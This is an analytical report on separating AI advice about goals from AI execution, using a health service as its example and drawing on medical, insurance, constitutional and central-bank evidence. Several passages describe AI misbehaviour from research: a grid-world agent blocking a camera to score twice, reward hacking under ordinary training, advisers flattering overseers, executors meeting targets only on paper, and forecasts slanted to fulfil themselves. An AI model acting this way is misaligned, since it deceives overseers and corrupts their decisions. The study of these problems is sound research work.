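The other method is MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, which Farquhar and colleagues used on the programming model. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action that maximises

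reward now + expected later rewards,

while MONA chooses the one that maximises

reward now + overseer's approval.

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help in future. The overseer makes this estimate before the action is taken and can do as much research as they like.

Suppose an overseer gives an approval score of 0.6 for recommending waiting lists and 0.7 for recommending rare diseases. If the AI also collects the later reward for execution, which is 0.95 for waiting lists and 0.60 for rare diseases, the totals are 1.55 and 1.30, so it learns to recommend waiting lists. Under MONA, only the approval score counts for the advice, so the AI learns to recommend rare diseases.

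Besides the programming and loan experiments, Farquhar and colleagues built a small grid world in which an agent is meant to push only one block into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a block going in, but the agent can obstruct the camera's view and score twice. Using the team's released data, Heath (2026) reports in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* that an agent with ordinary training cheated in 91.5% of cases, while the MONA agent never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

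That MONA agent had a perfect overseer. When Heath replaced it with one that had learned from examples, the best run still showed no cheating, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. An agent can therefore avoid cheating simply by failing at the task. Heath attributes the low rate mainly to insufficient optimisation. Training lasted only about 1,500 steps, against roughly a million in the original, so the result does not measure how much a learned overseer would reduce performance in practice.

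MONA's more lasting drawback is that it cannot reward good ideas whose value the overseer fails to see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. It looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. The researchers think the method is probably unnecessary for current systems, and present it as preparation for much more capable ones.

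MONA also leaves the adviser with an incentive to flatter its overseer, because it prevents cheating that needs several steps and flattery can take just one. If the overseer is the board, training on the board's approval could replace an adviser that favours easy goals with one that repeats the board's existing opinions. A more expert overseer does not fully solve the problem. Farquhar and colleagues discuss using a prediction market, and warn that traders might correctly foresee that a dishonest plan will earn a high reward and so price it highly. In the health service, traders might back waiting lists as a goal because they expected the executor to clear them only on paper.

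### Conflicts that separation leaves in place

The assistants in So and Imas's experiment recommended an investment decision and took no part in carrying it out, yet their advice still shifted in favour of the chief executive's bonus. Separation removes the stake that comes from carrying out a decision, but not any stake that comes from the adviser's supervisor, owner or developer.

*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that a developer has a conflict of interest if it earns money from keeping users engaged and also controls the AI's training, persona and memory. The developer may correct a particular bad behaviour, but it will make its next decision under the same conflict. The paper proposes safeguards including independent review of training and evaluation.

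The fifth premise is therefore true only in the limited sense that separation removes one source of bias. Whether separation is worthwhile depends on how that bias compares with the communication loss, meaning the harm done when only part of the adviser's knowledge reaches the board or the executor. If the bias is small, or the board can name the conflict and instruct the AI to disregard it, a single system may be the better choice.

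### Keeping contests from settling values

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has a similar concern about whole societies. He distinguishes deliberation, in which people work out what they want and resolve their disagreements, from competition, in which they make money, run political campaigns and fight wars. Competition pushes people towards whatever values help them win, and towards relying on whichever AI is available first. Christiano wants to decouple the two, so that what people come to value does not depend on what helps them win or on which values are easiest to give an AI.

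Christiano proposes that AI systems compete on people's behalf, earning money and keeping them safe, while the people deliberate at their own pace. Once they know what they want, they tell the AIs how to use the resources. Pausing competition until people had made up their minds would instead require halting much economic development as well as war. Christiano's proposal works only if the AIs act for their owners. A misaligned AI might end up competing with its owner as well.

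The wider argument covers cases that a separate adviser would not fix. A region that put waiting lists first might produce better figures than one that put rare diseases first, and so attract more funding. Other regions would then copy it. Competition for funding would have set the priority, even if every region had an unbiased adviser.

One of Christiano's doubts about his own proposal concerns persuasion. People need to hear one another's arguments to deliberate well, but the same conversations let them manipulate one another, which gives each side a reason to become more capable faster than the other. They could deliberate separately for a time, or agree to rule out some kinds of manipulation, but he knows of no clean solution.

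Christiano also worries about losing competition as a check. Normally, a community that reasons badly or acts carelessly loses influence to those that do better. If its AI systems protect its resources whatever it believes, it can spend them on projects that nobody really likes. He does not think competition is a reliable safeguard. On balance he still favours decoupling, perhaps while keeping some milder forms of competition, such as states competing to be good places to live.

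The health service's adviser could have the same problem on a smaller scale. If it never learns how the purchasing went, it can keep recommending aims that no executor could achieve. The board can show it the results of earlier years, as long as the developer doesn't use them to calculate its reward.

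## Evidence from medicine and financial advice

Doctors, dentists and insurance agents often tell customers what they need and then earn money by supplying it. Researchers have measured how much this biases the advice, and some governments have tried to prevent that bias by giving the two jobs to different people.

### One patient and 180 dentists

Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2017), in *Health Services as Credence Goods*, sent the same test patient to 180 randomly chosen Swiss dentists. The patient had early tooth decay that had not got through the enamel. Swiss guidelines advise against filling such decay, and four dentists who helped with the study agreed. At every visit, the patient showed the same X-ray and asked for an examination, a recommendation and a cost estimate.

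Fifty of the dentists, or 28%, recommended treatment that the patient did not need. Their estimates averaged 535 Swiss francs, then about $550. They each proposed between one and six fillings, and together they named 13 different teeth. This disagreement suggests that some of them misread the X-ray or judged it differently, and were not simply seeking a fee.

Money probably played a part too. The chance of an unnecessary recommendation fell by more than one percentage point for every extra day that a patient had to wait for the dentist's next free appointment, as one would expect if less busy dentists were looking for work. On some visits the patient mentioned having sent the X-ray to an internet service for another opinion, but this made no significant difference.

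All 180 dentists could have earned money from the fillings, so the study doesn't show how many would have recommended them without that incentive. A 2014 audit of Chinese hospitals, which Gottschalk and colleagues summarise, comes closer to testing this. The test patients differed in whether they had insurance and whether they indicated that they would buy their drugs at the hospital. Doctors wrote more expensive prescriptions for insured patients, but only when the doctors would receive a share of the sale.

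Bad advice has causes other than money. In an audit in India, 70% of health care providers gave test patients some unnecessary treatment, and the rate was high in both public and private practice. Doctors who worked in both sectors did better on every measure of quality in their private clinics. A financial stake may therefore make doctors take more care, in which case removing it would lower the quality of care.

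### Life insurance in India

Buying life insurance involves choosing between goals, since a family has to weigh spending now against protection later. In *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*, Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2017) tested the advice of Indian life insurance agents. The agents overwhelmingly recommended products that paid them high commissions and were strictly dominated, meaning that customers could have bought something at least as good in every respect and better in some. According to Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, as few as 5% of recommendations in this setting were suitable.

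The agents also went along with what uninformed customers already believed, even when it was wrong. They seemed to aim for the highest possible premium, which raised their commission, and to pay less attention to how much cover the customer needed. Customers who appeared knowledgeable got better advice. A later survey of the agents suggested that commissions were only part of the explanation, because many agents did not know their products well.

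A new rule then required agents to disclose their commission on one product, so they recommended other high-commission products that the rule did not cover. Disclosure can backfire even when the rule covers every product. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer cite 2011 research suggesting that disclosure can make advice more biased and customers less likely to reject it. With AI models, So and Imas got better results by telling the adviser to disregard a bonus, whereas a disclosure rule only tells the customer that the adviser has one.

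Disclosure leaves the commission in place. A ban would remove it, but customers would then have to pay for advice another way, and those who could not or would not might go without. A laboratory experiment on medical advice produced this kind of loss.

### A laboratory market with two doctors

In *Separation of prescription and treatment in health care markets*, Greiner, Zhang and Tang (2017) had participants play doctors and patients. In the basic version, the same doctor diagnosed the problem, recommended a treatment, supplied it and was paid for it. These doctors often sold patients more treatment than they needed. Some sold too little, which the theory had not predicted.

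In another version, a second doctor diagnosed and prescribed for free, and the first only supplied the treatment. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report that prices fell and overtreatment dropped by 26%, but undertreatment rose by 19%. The changes in treatment largely cancelled out, leaving an overall efficiency gain of 5%, too small to distinguish from chance.

Greiner and colleagues also tried letting each doctor set a price. Efficiency fell because the two prices together often exceeded what the patient could expect to gain, so the patient stayed away. For example, if a cure is worth 100 to the patient on average, the patient would accept a charge of 45 for the diagnosis or 65 for the treatment, but not both. Both doctors then earn nothing, and the patient gets neither advice nor treatment. A health service that bought an AI adviser and an AI executor from separate companies could have the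 same problem unless it negotiated the two contracts together.

Other experiments have compared ways of paying a single doctor. Doctors paid for each treatment tend to provide too much, and those paid a fixed sum for each patient tend to provide too little. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer see the same trade-off in the choice between joint and separate provision. Removing the reward for doing more does not give the adviser a reason to find the right amount.

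They describe one theoretical solution, which Bester and Dahm published in 2018. A patient hires one expert to diagnose and another to treat, and neither the effort that goes into the diagnosis nor its result is visible to the patient. The patient pays the same total for a cheap treatment whether or not it works, but the experts divide the money differently. With invented figures:

| Result of the cheap treatment | Diagnosing expert receives | Treating expert receives | Patient pays |
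|---|---|---|---|
| It works | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| It fails | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The diagnosing expert now loses 20 by guessing wrong, and the patient saves nothing by falsely reporting a failure. This contract could not work with a single expert, because any money the expert lost after a failure would go back to the patient, who would then have a reason to complain about a treatment that had worked.

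In this scheme, separation removes a bad incentive and also allows a good one. The scheme assumes that the treating expert will not botch the job, even though that expert earns more from a failure. It also works only if the patient can see the failure, and a wrongly chosen goal may not cause a visible one.

### Taiwan's exemption for clinics with a pharmacist

Until 1997, doctors in Taiwan sold the drugs they prescribed. They bought them for much less than the national insurer paid them, and kept the difference. The government then began to ban doctors from dispensing drugs, one area at a time, once each had enough independent pharmacies. Doctors protested and won an exemption for clinics that employed a licensed pharmacist on site. The government also raised the consultation fee by 25 Taiwanese dollars (about 80 US cents) a visit to make up for lost drug income, and doubled the dispensing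 fee. Both increases offset some of what it hoped to save on drugs.

Chen, Gertler and Yang (2013), in *Moral Hazard and Economies of Scope in Physician Ownership*, used insurance claims from 1997 to 2000 to measure the effect. They compared clinics that came under the rule with clinics in the same municipalities that already had a pharmacist, before and after the rule took effect. Drug spending fell by 7.1% at clinics that came under the rule and did not hire a pharmacist. They conclude that owning a pharmacy led doctors to prescribe 7.6% more.

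The rule also exempted young and elderly patients. Spending on these patients changed little or not at all, even in clinics that came under the rule, so the loss of profit is a more likely explanation for the fall than some other change that affected the same clinics at the same time.

The effect on the whole system was much smaller. The clinics without a pharmacist had treated only 40% of patients, and 38% of those clinics soon hired one. Doctors who could no longer profit from drugs also ordered slightly more diagnostic tests. Across all clinics, drug spending fell by 1.7% and total spending by 0.5%. An earlier study of the first two cities had found far larger reductions, perhaps because it covered only nine months, before many clinics had found ways to avoid the rule.

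Chen and colleagues work out which clinics would do so. Hiring a pharmacist pays if

number of patients > fixed cost of a pharmacy ÷ extra profit per patient.

A pharmacist's monthly pay rose from about $625 to $1,870 in the years after the rule began. If dispensing brought in an extra dollar per visit, a clinic would need 1,870 visits a month to cover the higher salary. Busy clinics therefore had the most to gain from the exemption, and the clinics that used it averaged 68% more visits than those that did not. The rule ended up applying mainly to small practices, which wrote fewer of the prescriptions.

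The exemption has lasted. *Pharmacist Workforce at Primary Care Clinics* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2021) found that 52.1% of the 11,546 clinics it counted in 2016 employed pharmacists. Some doctors had gone further and set up a pharmacy next door with a pharmacist as manager, which let them collect one fee for sending a prescription out and another for filling it. By one estimate, about a third of Taiwan's pharmacies were of this kind in 2006.

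### South Korea's stricter rule

South Korea separated prescribing from dispensing in 2000. Many clinics had once earned more than 40% of their revenue from drugs, and doctors went on strike over the change. To settle the dispute, the government raised doctors' fees by as much as 44%.

Drug spending kept rising. *Consumption of pharmaceutical drugs in exception region* (Yuk, Han and colleagues, 2015) reports that it rose from 1.0% of national income in 2000 to 1.6% in 2010, while the average for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, rose from 1.3% to 1.4%. Spending might have risen even faster without the reform, so these figures do not prove that the reform failed.

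The study also compared pharmacies inside and outside areas that the government had exempted from the prescription requirement, mostly rural places with few clinics or pharmacies. In the exempt areas, a pharmacist may supply drugs without a doctor's prescription, so the seller decides what the customer needs. The share of spending on painkillers, fever reducers and anti-inflammatory drugs was 3.2 percentage points higher at these pharmacies, and the share on steroid hormones was 0.7 points higher. The share on psychiatric drugs did not differ significantly. The comparison adjusts for the pharmacist's age and the region's income, among other things, but not for how ill the customers were, and only 309 of the 16,455 pharmacies were in exempt areas.

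These areas are exempt because separation requires two sets of people. Where a region had only a pharmacist, the government let that person fill both roles so that residents could still get medicine conveniently.

### Dispensing doctors in Zurich

In the Swiss canton of Zurich, some doctors dispense drugs and others only prescribe them. *Physician drug dispensing in Switzerland* (Trottmann, Frueh and colleagues, 2016) compared the insurance claims of 101,784 patients there for the first half of 2013. About 54% of the patients got most of their drugs directly from a doctor.

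| Outcome | Patients of dispensing doctors, against similar patients of other doctors |
|---|---|
| Number of different active ingredients | 2.5% higher |
| Spending on drugs | 7% lower |
| Spending on doctors' services | 6.5% higher |
| Total health spending | No significant difference |

These patients took more kinds of drug but paid less for them, because they more often received generics, the cheaper copies of brand-name drugs. Dispensing doctors may know more about prices, and they may also earn more from generics, whose makers compete by offering them rebates. So the profit motive probably pushed doctors towards prescribing more drugs but also cheaper ones, and the cheaper drugs saved patients and insurers money. The harm from a conflict of interest depends on which advice benefits the adviser. If the goal that is easiest for an AI executor is also the best one for patients, its bias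 does the board no harm.

The Zurich doctors had chosen whether to dispense, so those who did may have differed in other ways from those who did not. Other Swiss studies have reached the opposite conclusion about drug costs. One found that dispensing raised them by 25% for general practitioners and 15% for specialists. Trottmann and colleagues point out that this study counted every doctor with a permit to dispense, whether or not they used it, and measured costs per doctor. Patients who see several doctors look cheap on that measure because each doctor accounts for only part of their costs.

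### What a single expert can do better

Having one expert do both jobs can save work or improve the result, which economists call economies of scope. A mechanic who has taken an engine apart to find the fault has already done some of the repair. Dulleck and Kerschbamer expected these savings to be large in surgery and car repair but small in prescribing and selling drugs. The Asian reforms therefore tried separation in a field where it should sacrifice little of this advantage.

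Chen, Gertler and Yang found no such benefits in Taiwan. Patients with diabetes or high blood pressure were no better at keeping up their medication when the clinic had its own pharmacy. An in-house pharmacy also did not prevent more of the complications that good care can avoid.

Heart disease is a harder test, because deciding on an operation takes much of the same knowledge as performing it. In *Tradeoffs from Integrating Diagnosis and Treatment in Markets for Health Care*, Afendulis and Kessler (2007) compared elderly Americans with coronary artery disease who were diagnosed by a cardiologist who could also provide surgical treatment with those diagnosed by one who could not. Diagnosis by a cardiologist who could do both led to higher spending and similar health outcomes.

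In these results, joint provision cost more and did not leave patients healthier on average. But that average could result from better choices about who needs surgery, offset by worse care of some other kind. The results support separation less than the Taiwanese ones do, because they leave open whether patients would lose something useful if the two jobs were split. Whether a health service should split them depends a lot on how much an AI learns from running the purchasing that it would need to know when advising on next year's aim.

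### From doctors to AI advisers

The dentists and their patient shared the goal of healthy teeth, so four other dentists could judge which recommendations were wrong. Nearly all of this evidence likewise concerns advice on how to reach a goal. Advice on which goal to choose may be easier to slant because it is harder to check, but none of these studies measured that.

The motives also differ. Taiwanese doctors responded to the profit on each prescription, and their prescribing changed once that profit disappeared. An AI can keep a tendency it learned in training after the reward that produced it is gone. If a health service took purchasing away from an AI that had learned to recommend easy goals, the AI might keep recommending them until its developer retrained it.

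Doctors also have reasons to resist financial temptation. They can lose their licence or reputation, and many care about their patients. In one experiment that Balafoutas and Kerschbamer cite, medical students showed more concern for patients' welfare than other students did. An AI has no licence to lose, and its developer's reputation is at risk rather than its own. Whether it has anything like a doctor's concern for patients depends on how well the developer trained it.

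A second opinion is less useful when it comes from a copy of the same AI model. If a patient visited two of the 180 Swiss dentists at random, the chance that both would recommend unnecessary treatment was only about 8%. Two copies of one model are much more likely to agree on the same bad advice. But copying also makes such advice easier to study. A tester can ask a model the same question thousands of times, changing only who profits from the answer, which no researcher could do with a dentist.

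Taiwan's exemption is the evidence here that applies most directly to AI. Exempt clinics had to have a pharmacist dispense the drugs, but the doctor could keep the profit, and prescribing continued as before. A health service would repeat the mistake if it required separate AI systems for advice and purchasing but bought both from a company that earned most of its money from the purchasing. It should expect to pay more for advice from an independent adviser, since no profits from purchasing would subsidise it.

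## Separation of powers and independent advisory bodies

Taiwan separated prescribing from dispensing so that doctors would not profit from the drugs they prescribed. Constitutions separate roles because people with power tend to use as much of it as they can get, whether or not they profit. But the constitutional tradition is mostly about separating deciding from executing, and has much less to do with advice.

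### Montesquieu and Madison

The French philosopher Montesquieu set out the classic argument for separating powers in *Of the Laws Which Establish Political Liberty, with Regard to the Constitution*, the eleventh book of *The Spirit of Laws* (1748). He distinguished the powers to make laws, carry out public decisions, and judge crimes and disputes. If one ruler or assembly both makes and enforces the laws, he argued, people have reason to fear that it will make tyrannical laws in order to enforce them tyrannically. He proposed that "power should be a check to power".

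Montesquieu distinguished the power of resolving, which is making a rule or amending someone else's, from the power of rejecting, which is only annulling it. He thought the executive should be able to reject laws to protect itself, but never to make them. He also warned that separate offices can amount to one power when the same group fills them, as in Venice, where the bodies that made laws, executed them and judged cases were all drawn from the nobility. A health service would be in a similar position if its AI adviser and its AI purchasing agent were copies of the same model.

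Forty years later, critics of the proposed United States constitution complained that it mixed the three powers. James Madison replied in *The Federalist 47* (1788) that they had misread Montesquieu, who objected only when the same people held the whole of two powers. In the English system that Montesquieu admired, the king could veto laws and appointed the judges. The American states also mixed the powers. Maryland's constitution declared that the three powers should be forever separate, yet its legislature chose the head of the executive and the executive chose the judges.

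Madison argued in *The Federalist 48* that the powers have to overlap to stay separate. Each branch needs some control over the others, because a written boundary, or "parchment barrier", does not stop a stronger branch from taking over a weaker one. Virginia's constitution required separation, but the legislature controlled the pay of judges and executive officers, so they were unlikely to resist it. Pennsylvania's council of censors met in 1783 and 1784 to review whether the government had followed the state constitution. The council found that the legislature had repeatedly violated the constitution, for example by varying judges' salaries that should have been fixed. It could report violations but had little power to end them, and Madison wrote in *The Federalist 50* that he had never heard of its findings changing what the legislature did.

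In *The Federalist 51*, Madison argued that each branch of government should have "a will of its own". Its members should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of other branches, and should not depend on them for their pay. He made an exception for judges, whom another branch could appoint because holding a permanent post would soon end any feeling of dependence on whoever appointed them. He also wrote that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition", meaning that each branch needed the legal means to resist the others and a personal motive to use them.

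### Six prohibitions, none of them about advice

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *The Separation of Powers Is a They, Not an It*, points out that the separation of powers is six separate rules. The legislature may not exercise executive or judicial power, the executive may not exercise legislative or judicial power, and the courts may not exercise legislative or executive power. Each rule needs its own defence and rests on a possibly mistaken judgement about how particular institutions are likely to behave.

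In the health service, the board most resembles a legislature and the purchasing AI an executive. The rule that the executive may not legislate would mean that the AI may not adopt its own goals. A single AI that both advises and purchases already obeys that rule, as long as the board really decides on the goals. The rule that the legislature may not execute would stop the board from placing orders itself, which nobody is proposing to allow or forbid. The other four rules concern courts, whose closest counterpart would be an auditor.

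None of the six prevents the executive from advising the legislature on what to aim for. The United States constitution expressly provides for such advice; *The Classic Concept*, a chapter on the American system, notes that the president can recommend measures to Congress. Barring an AI executor from giving goal advice would therefore be stricter than the American separation of powers, and needs a different argument, such as the conflict of interest.

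Sunstein's main defence of keeping lawmaking apart from enforcement does not apply to advisers either. Congress can make something a crime, but nobody goes to prison for it unless prosecutors separately choose to bring a case. This protects citizens, because two bodies must agree before the state acts against them. An adviser adds no such protection, because the board can act without its agreement. A veto would add it, but Sunstein also notes that an executive that is lazy, corrupt or influenced by private interests can fail to enforce good laws, such as those on clean air. An adviser with a veto and bad judgement could block good aims in the same way.

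### Central banks and the choice of goals

Central banking separates choosing a goal from pursuing it more exactly than constitutions do. Debelle and Fischer (1994), in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be*, distinguish two kinds of independence. Goal independence lets a bank choose the final aims of monetary policy, for example by deciding that steady output matters more than steady prices, and instrument independence lets it choose how to reach its aims. New Zealand's central bank had only instrument independence, because a contract with the government fixed its goals. Debelle and Fischer recommend this arrangement, with the bank accountable to elected politicians for the results.

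They tested it on 17 industrialised countries. Average inflation was about two percentage points lower where the law made monetary stability one of the central bank's goals. It was also about one percentage point lower for each extra point on a scale measuring the bank's freedom to choose how to pursue its goals. The rules on appointing governors and board members, and on the bank's other formal relations with the government, had no significant relationship with inflation.

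The estimates are rough. The one for a legal goal had a standard error of about 1.6 points when the comparison also included freedom over means, so on its own it could easily be due to chance. A public that strongly dislikes inflation might both demand an independent bank and keep inflation low by other means. In *Central Bank Independence in Retrospect* (2017), Debelle, then deputy governor of Australia's central bank, reported that the link between instrument independence and low inflation had survived another 20 years of data. But he conceded that, for rich countries, the case relies mostly on assertion, since nobody can know what would have happened with less independent banks.

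Debelle and Fischer thought central banks should not be free to choose their own goals, because a bank can become too devoted to one of them. Germany lost output worth about 3.6% of a year's national income for each percentage point by which its central bank reduced inflation in the early and mid-1980s. The United States lost about 1.8% per point in the same decade. The German bank hardly had to answer to the legislature, and Debelle and Fischer thought that such banks tend to neglect the cost of recessions. An AI that runs purchasing and is judged on waiting times could neglect other patients for a similar reason.

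The division also depends on a clear goal. After the 2008 financial crisis, central banks took more responsibility for financial stability, but governments have generally not defined that goal clearly. Debelle asks who should define it and whether it might conflict with the inflation target. Until a government answers, its central bank has to settle some of these questions itself, much as a purchasing AI would if the board told it only to shorten the waiting lists.

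This model does not specify who should advise the government on its inflation target. The decider controls the goal but can still take advice on it from the executor.

### Companies keep proposing and executing together

Large companies go further and usually expect the people who will execute a plan to propose it. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, divide a decision into four steps:

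| Step | In the health service | Who does it in a large company |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | Proposing to spend the money on operations | Managers |
| Ratification | Voting on the proposal | Directors, or more senior managers |
| Implementation | Buying the operations | Managers |
| Monitoring | Measuring the results and setting rewards | Directors, or more senior managers |

In "Separation of Ownership and Control" (1983), Fama and Jensen argue that managers can safely both propose and implement decisions as long as somebody else ratifies and monitors them. They find this pattern in large companies, professional partnerships, mutual funds and nonprofits. The people who make decisions in these organisations bear little of the financial loss from bad ones, so somebody has to check them.

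They favor keeping the two jobs together because useful knowledge is often hard to pass on. A manager who runs operating theatres knows which surgeons work well together and which equipment keeps breaking down. A separate planner would have to collect this information and would miss some of it. In small firms, where one or two people know everything that matters, the same people can even approve their own proposals. The firm protects itself by making them its owners, so that they lose their own money when they make mistakes. An AI has no money of its own to lose, so this protection is not available for it.

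This is the strongest institutional precedent for a single system with an independent board above it. But Fama and Jensen's evidence is that such organisations survive in competition with others, which is only indirect evidence that they make decisions well. A regional health service may survive for decades while making decisions poorly. Investors in a company also mostly want the same thing, a higher return, so directors can judge proposals by expected profit. The board of the health service has no similar measure for comparing 20,000 operations with treatment for 250 people with rare diseases. The company model therefore gives more support for combining execution with advice on means than for combining it with advice on goals.

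### Governments that forecast their own budgets

Governments that forecast their own revenue have a reason to be optimistic, because a high forecast lets them avoid cutting spending or raising taxes. *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Frankel, 2011) compared official forecasts from 33 countries with what happened.

| How far ahead | Average overestimate of the budget balance | Average overestimate of economic growth |
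|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.2% of GDP | 0.4 percentage points |
| Two years | 0.8% of GDP | 1.1 percentage points |
| Three years | 1.5% of GDP | 1.8 percentage points |

For every percentage point by which growth fell short of the forecast, the budget balance was worse than forecast by about half a per cent of GDP (gross domestic product, the value of everything an economy produces in a year). Three-year-ahead forecasts of the budget balance in the United States and the United Kingdom were too high by around 3% of GDP, about the size of their actual deficits, so both governments were in effect repeatedly predicting that their deficits would disappear.

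A strict target made the problem worse. Euro countries were subject to the Stability and Growth Pact, which limits deficits, and their forecasts were even more biased than those of other countries. Frankel argues that political leaders met the limit by changing their forecasts instead of their policies. A health service could get the same result if it gave an AI executor a demanding target and relied on the executor's forecast to decide whether the target was achievable.

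Many countries have set up fiscal councils, independent bodies that assess the government's budget plans but cannot tax or spend. Some governments have a duty to "comply or explain". Under principles the European Commission set out in 2012, for example, a government should follow certain assessments by its fiscal council or explain publicly why it has not. Chile went further and made outside experts' figures part of the budget calculation.

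### Chile's forecasting panels

Since 2000, Chile has set its budget by a structural balance, which is the balance the government would have if the economy were on its long-run trend and copper, the country's main export, sold at its long-run price. The rule can allow a deficit in a slump, because revenue should recover. An inflated estimate of the trend or the long-run copper price would justify more spending. Panels of outside experts make both estimates, as Frankel explains in *A Solution to Overoptimistic Forecasts and Fiscal Procyclicality* (2011).

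The panels are not fully independent, because the finance ministry and its budget office, Dipres, convene them (Ministerio de Hacienda, 2025). But according to the ministry, a 2019 decree requires it to calculate the long-run figures from the experts' projections by a published method. Dipres reports that in one round all 25 experts it invited sent projections, which it published without names. Leaving out the names makes it hard to punish an expert for an unwelcome figure, and with 25 answers no single expert is likely to have much influence.

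Frankel found that Chile's official forecasts were not over-optimistic, even in booms. Its one-year growth forecasts were too low by 0.8 percentage points on average. The government ran surpluses during the expansion of 2002 to 2007 and could afford to support the economy when the global recession came.

This is one country, so it is hard to know how much credit the panels deserve. Canada, New Zealand and South Africa also had budget forecasts that were too pessimistic on average. A rising copper price during much of the period probably helped too, by bringing in more revenue than a cautious forecaster would have expected.

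Chile's later record is worse. Torres (2026), an academic at Chile's Universidad San Sebastián, compares the government's structural balance targets with the results. In 2022 the government ran a structural surplus of 0.5% of GDP, when its target allowed a deficit of 3.9%. It then missed its target by 0.6 points of GDP in 2023, 1.4 in 2024 and 2.1 in 2025. The 2025 miss would have been 2.6 points if the government had not relaxed that year's target from a deficit of 1.1% to 1.6%.

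Torres blames persistent overestimates of revenue. The panels still met every year, but they estimate only the long-run trend and the copper price. The government forecasts the coming year's revenue itself, so that forecast could be too optimistic despite the panels' work. OCEC UDP (2025), an economic research centre in Santiago, likewise found that the finance ministry's growth forecasts for the following year had become more optimistic than under earlier governments, although actual growth over the previous three years had been close to the ministry's projections.

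Chile also has a fiscal council, the Consejo Fiscal Autónomo, whose members the president appoints with the Senate's approval. By law it attends the panels as an observer, according to its *Análisis y recomendaciones sobre el funcionamiento de los Comités Consultivos* (2021). According to Torres, it warned insistently about the revenue forecasts. In 2025 the council reported that years of structural deficits had brought public debt close to 45% of GDP, the highest level it considers prudent. The council publicly questioned the government's stated reasons for relaxing its targets, but the deficit still grew.

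### The UK Climate Change Committee

Budget forecasts can be checked against the actual figures when the year ends. The UK Climate Change Committee's work is much closer to advice on goals, because it recommends how quickly the country should cut greenhouse gas emissions. That depends partly on science and partly on how much people today should pay to prevent harm to people later.

The Climate Change Committee would fail Madison's tests of independence, because the UK and devolved governments it advises appoint its members and fund its work under the Climate Change Act 2008. Its influence comes mainly from procedure. It publishes its advice on each carbon budget, a legal cap on emissions over five years, and ministers who want a different cap have to publish their reasons. It also reports to Parliament every year on progress, and the government has to respond.

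In 2021 ministers set the emissions cap for 2033 to 2037 at 965 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, as the committee had recommended. But in 2024 the committee judged that credible plans covered only a third of the cuts needed to meet the country's 2030 target. Its advice seems to have influenced ministers' goals more than their actions. Even the effect on goals is uncertain, since ministers might have chosen similar caps without the advice, and nobody can check afterwards whether 965 million tonnes was the right number.

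### What an AI adviser lacks

Madison relied on branches of government to defend themselves. A president can veto a bill that would weaken the presidency, and usually wants to. The health service's AI adviser could not block a purchase and, if well trained, would gain nothing from having its advice accepted. Training it to care about winning arguments with the executor would give it the kind of personal motive Madison relied on, but would also give it a new stake in the answer. Someone else, such as a patients' group, an auditor or a dissenting board member, therefore has to object when the board ignores good advice.

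An AI adviser is also much easier to change than a committee. A government that resents its fiscal council can cut the council's budget or wait for members' terms to end, but both take time and attract attention, and a member who resigns can tell the newspapers why. A board that dislikes an AI's recommendation can reword the question, alter the AI's instructions or ask again until it gets an answer it likes. With enough money, it can have the developer retrain the model. If the adviser first recommended focusing on rare diseases and later on waiting lists, patients might see only the later recommendation.

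Madison's exception for judges suggests a partial remedy. The board could choose the adviser but, for a fixed term, could change it only with the consent of an outside body. This would preserve the adviser's faults as well as its independence, so the outside body would also need the power to order corrections and publish what it had changed.

Making an AI adviser completely independent would be a mistake. Unlike courts and legislatures, it has no constitutional claim to power. Debelle defends unelected central bankers on the grounds that elected politicians set their goals and hold them accountable for meeting them. That defence doesn't apply to an adviser that helps choose the goals. Montesquieu thought that nobody should be able to put the king on trial, but that his ministers could be questioned and punished for bad counsel. There is no obvious way to punish an AI, so the company that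 trained it or the official who selected it would have to answer for its advice instead.

### When independent advice has mattered

Chile is the most useful comparison because its budget process has used two kinds of advice. The panels' estimates go into the calculation even if the finance minister disagrees with them, while the fiscal council's warnings matter only if the government acts on them. Frankel's favourable results come from the period when the panels were the main safeguard, and the revenue overestimates later continued despite the council's warnings. This suggests that advice has more effect when a rule requires the government to use it than when the government can ignore it. The evidence is only suggestive because governments and economic conditions also changed between the two periods.

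A rule of this kind works best for numbers. The health service could require its board to use an outside estimate of how many people would miss treatment under each aim. Making the choice between the aims automatic, however, would hand the decision to the adviser. For that choice, the health service can probably impose at most a duty to "comply or explain", which is weak unless the explanation goes to somebody who can reject it. The Pennsylvania censors had no such backing. A regional board could be required to explain itself to the health ministry that funds it.

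The advice also has to cover every figure that could change the decision. Chile's panels controlled the long-run estimates but not the revenue forecast. Similarly, India's disclosure rule covered one insurance product, and agents switched to selling others. If an independent adviser ranked the health service's aims but the executor still estimated their cost and chance of success, the executor could influence the ranking through those estimates.

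The evidence for Madison's rules on appointment and pay is more mixed. Appointment rules did not predict inflation in Debelle and Fischer's study. Chile's panels and the UK committee have both had some influence, even though the governments they advise convene or appoint them. Their methods or advice are public, and the law gives them a definite role in the decision. With an AI adviser, the board would have to publish the question, the instructions, every answer it received and the model version used. Otherwise it could consult the adviser many times and publish only the answer it wanted.

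## Advisers with no stake in the outcome

Fixed terms and published questions can protect an adviser from the people it advises, but they can't remove a stake it acquired in training. Some researchers therefore want to build a disinterested predictor, a system trained only to estimate probabilities and never rewarded for the consequences of its answers.

An AI adviser rewarded for accurate forecasts still has a stake in the outcome, because a forecast can change what it predicts. Suppose an AI tells the board that a new clinic for rare diseases will probably fail. The board trims the clinic's budget, specialists turn down jobs there, and the clinic fails. Had the AI forecast success, the specialists might have come and the clinic might have succeeded. Either forecast could have come true, so an AI rewarded for accuracy could learn to give whichever one leads to the more predictable outcome.

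Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, gives the example of a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too, so a forecast of 10% would make itself correct, and so would a forecast of 90%. An oracle that picks one of these numbers makes a decision about her company that she didn't ask it to make.

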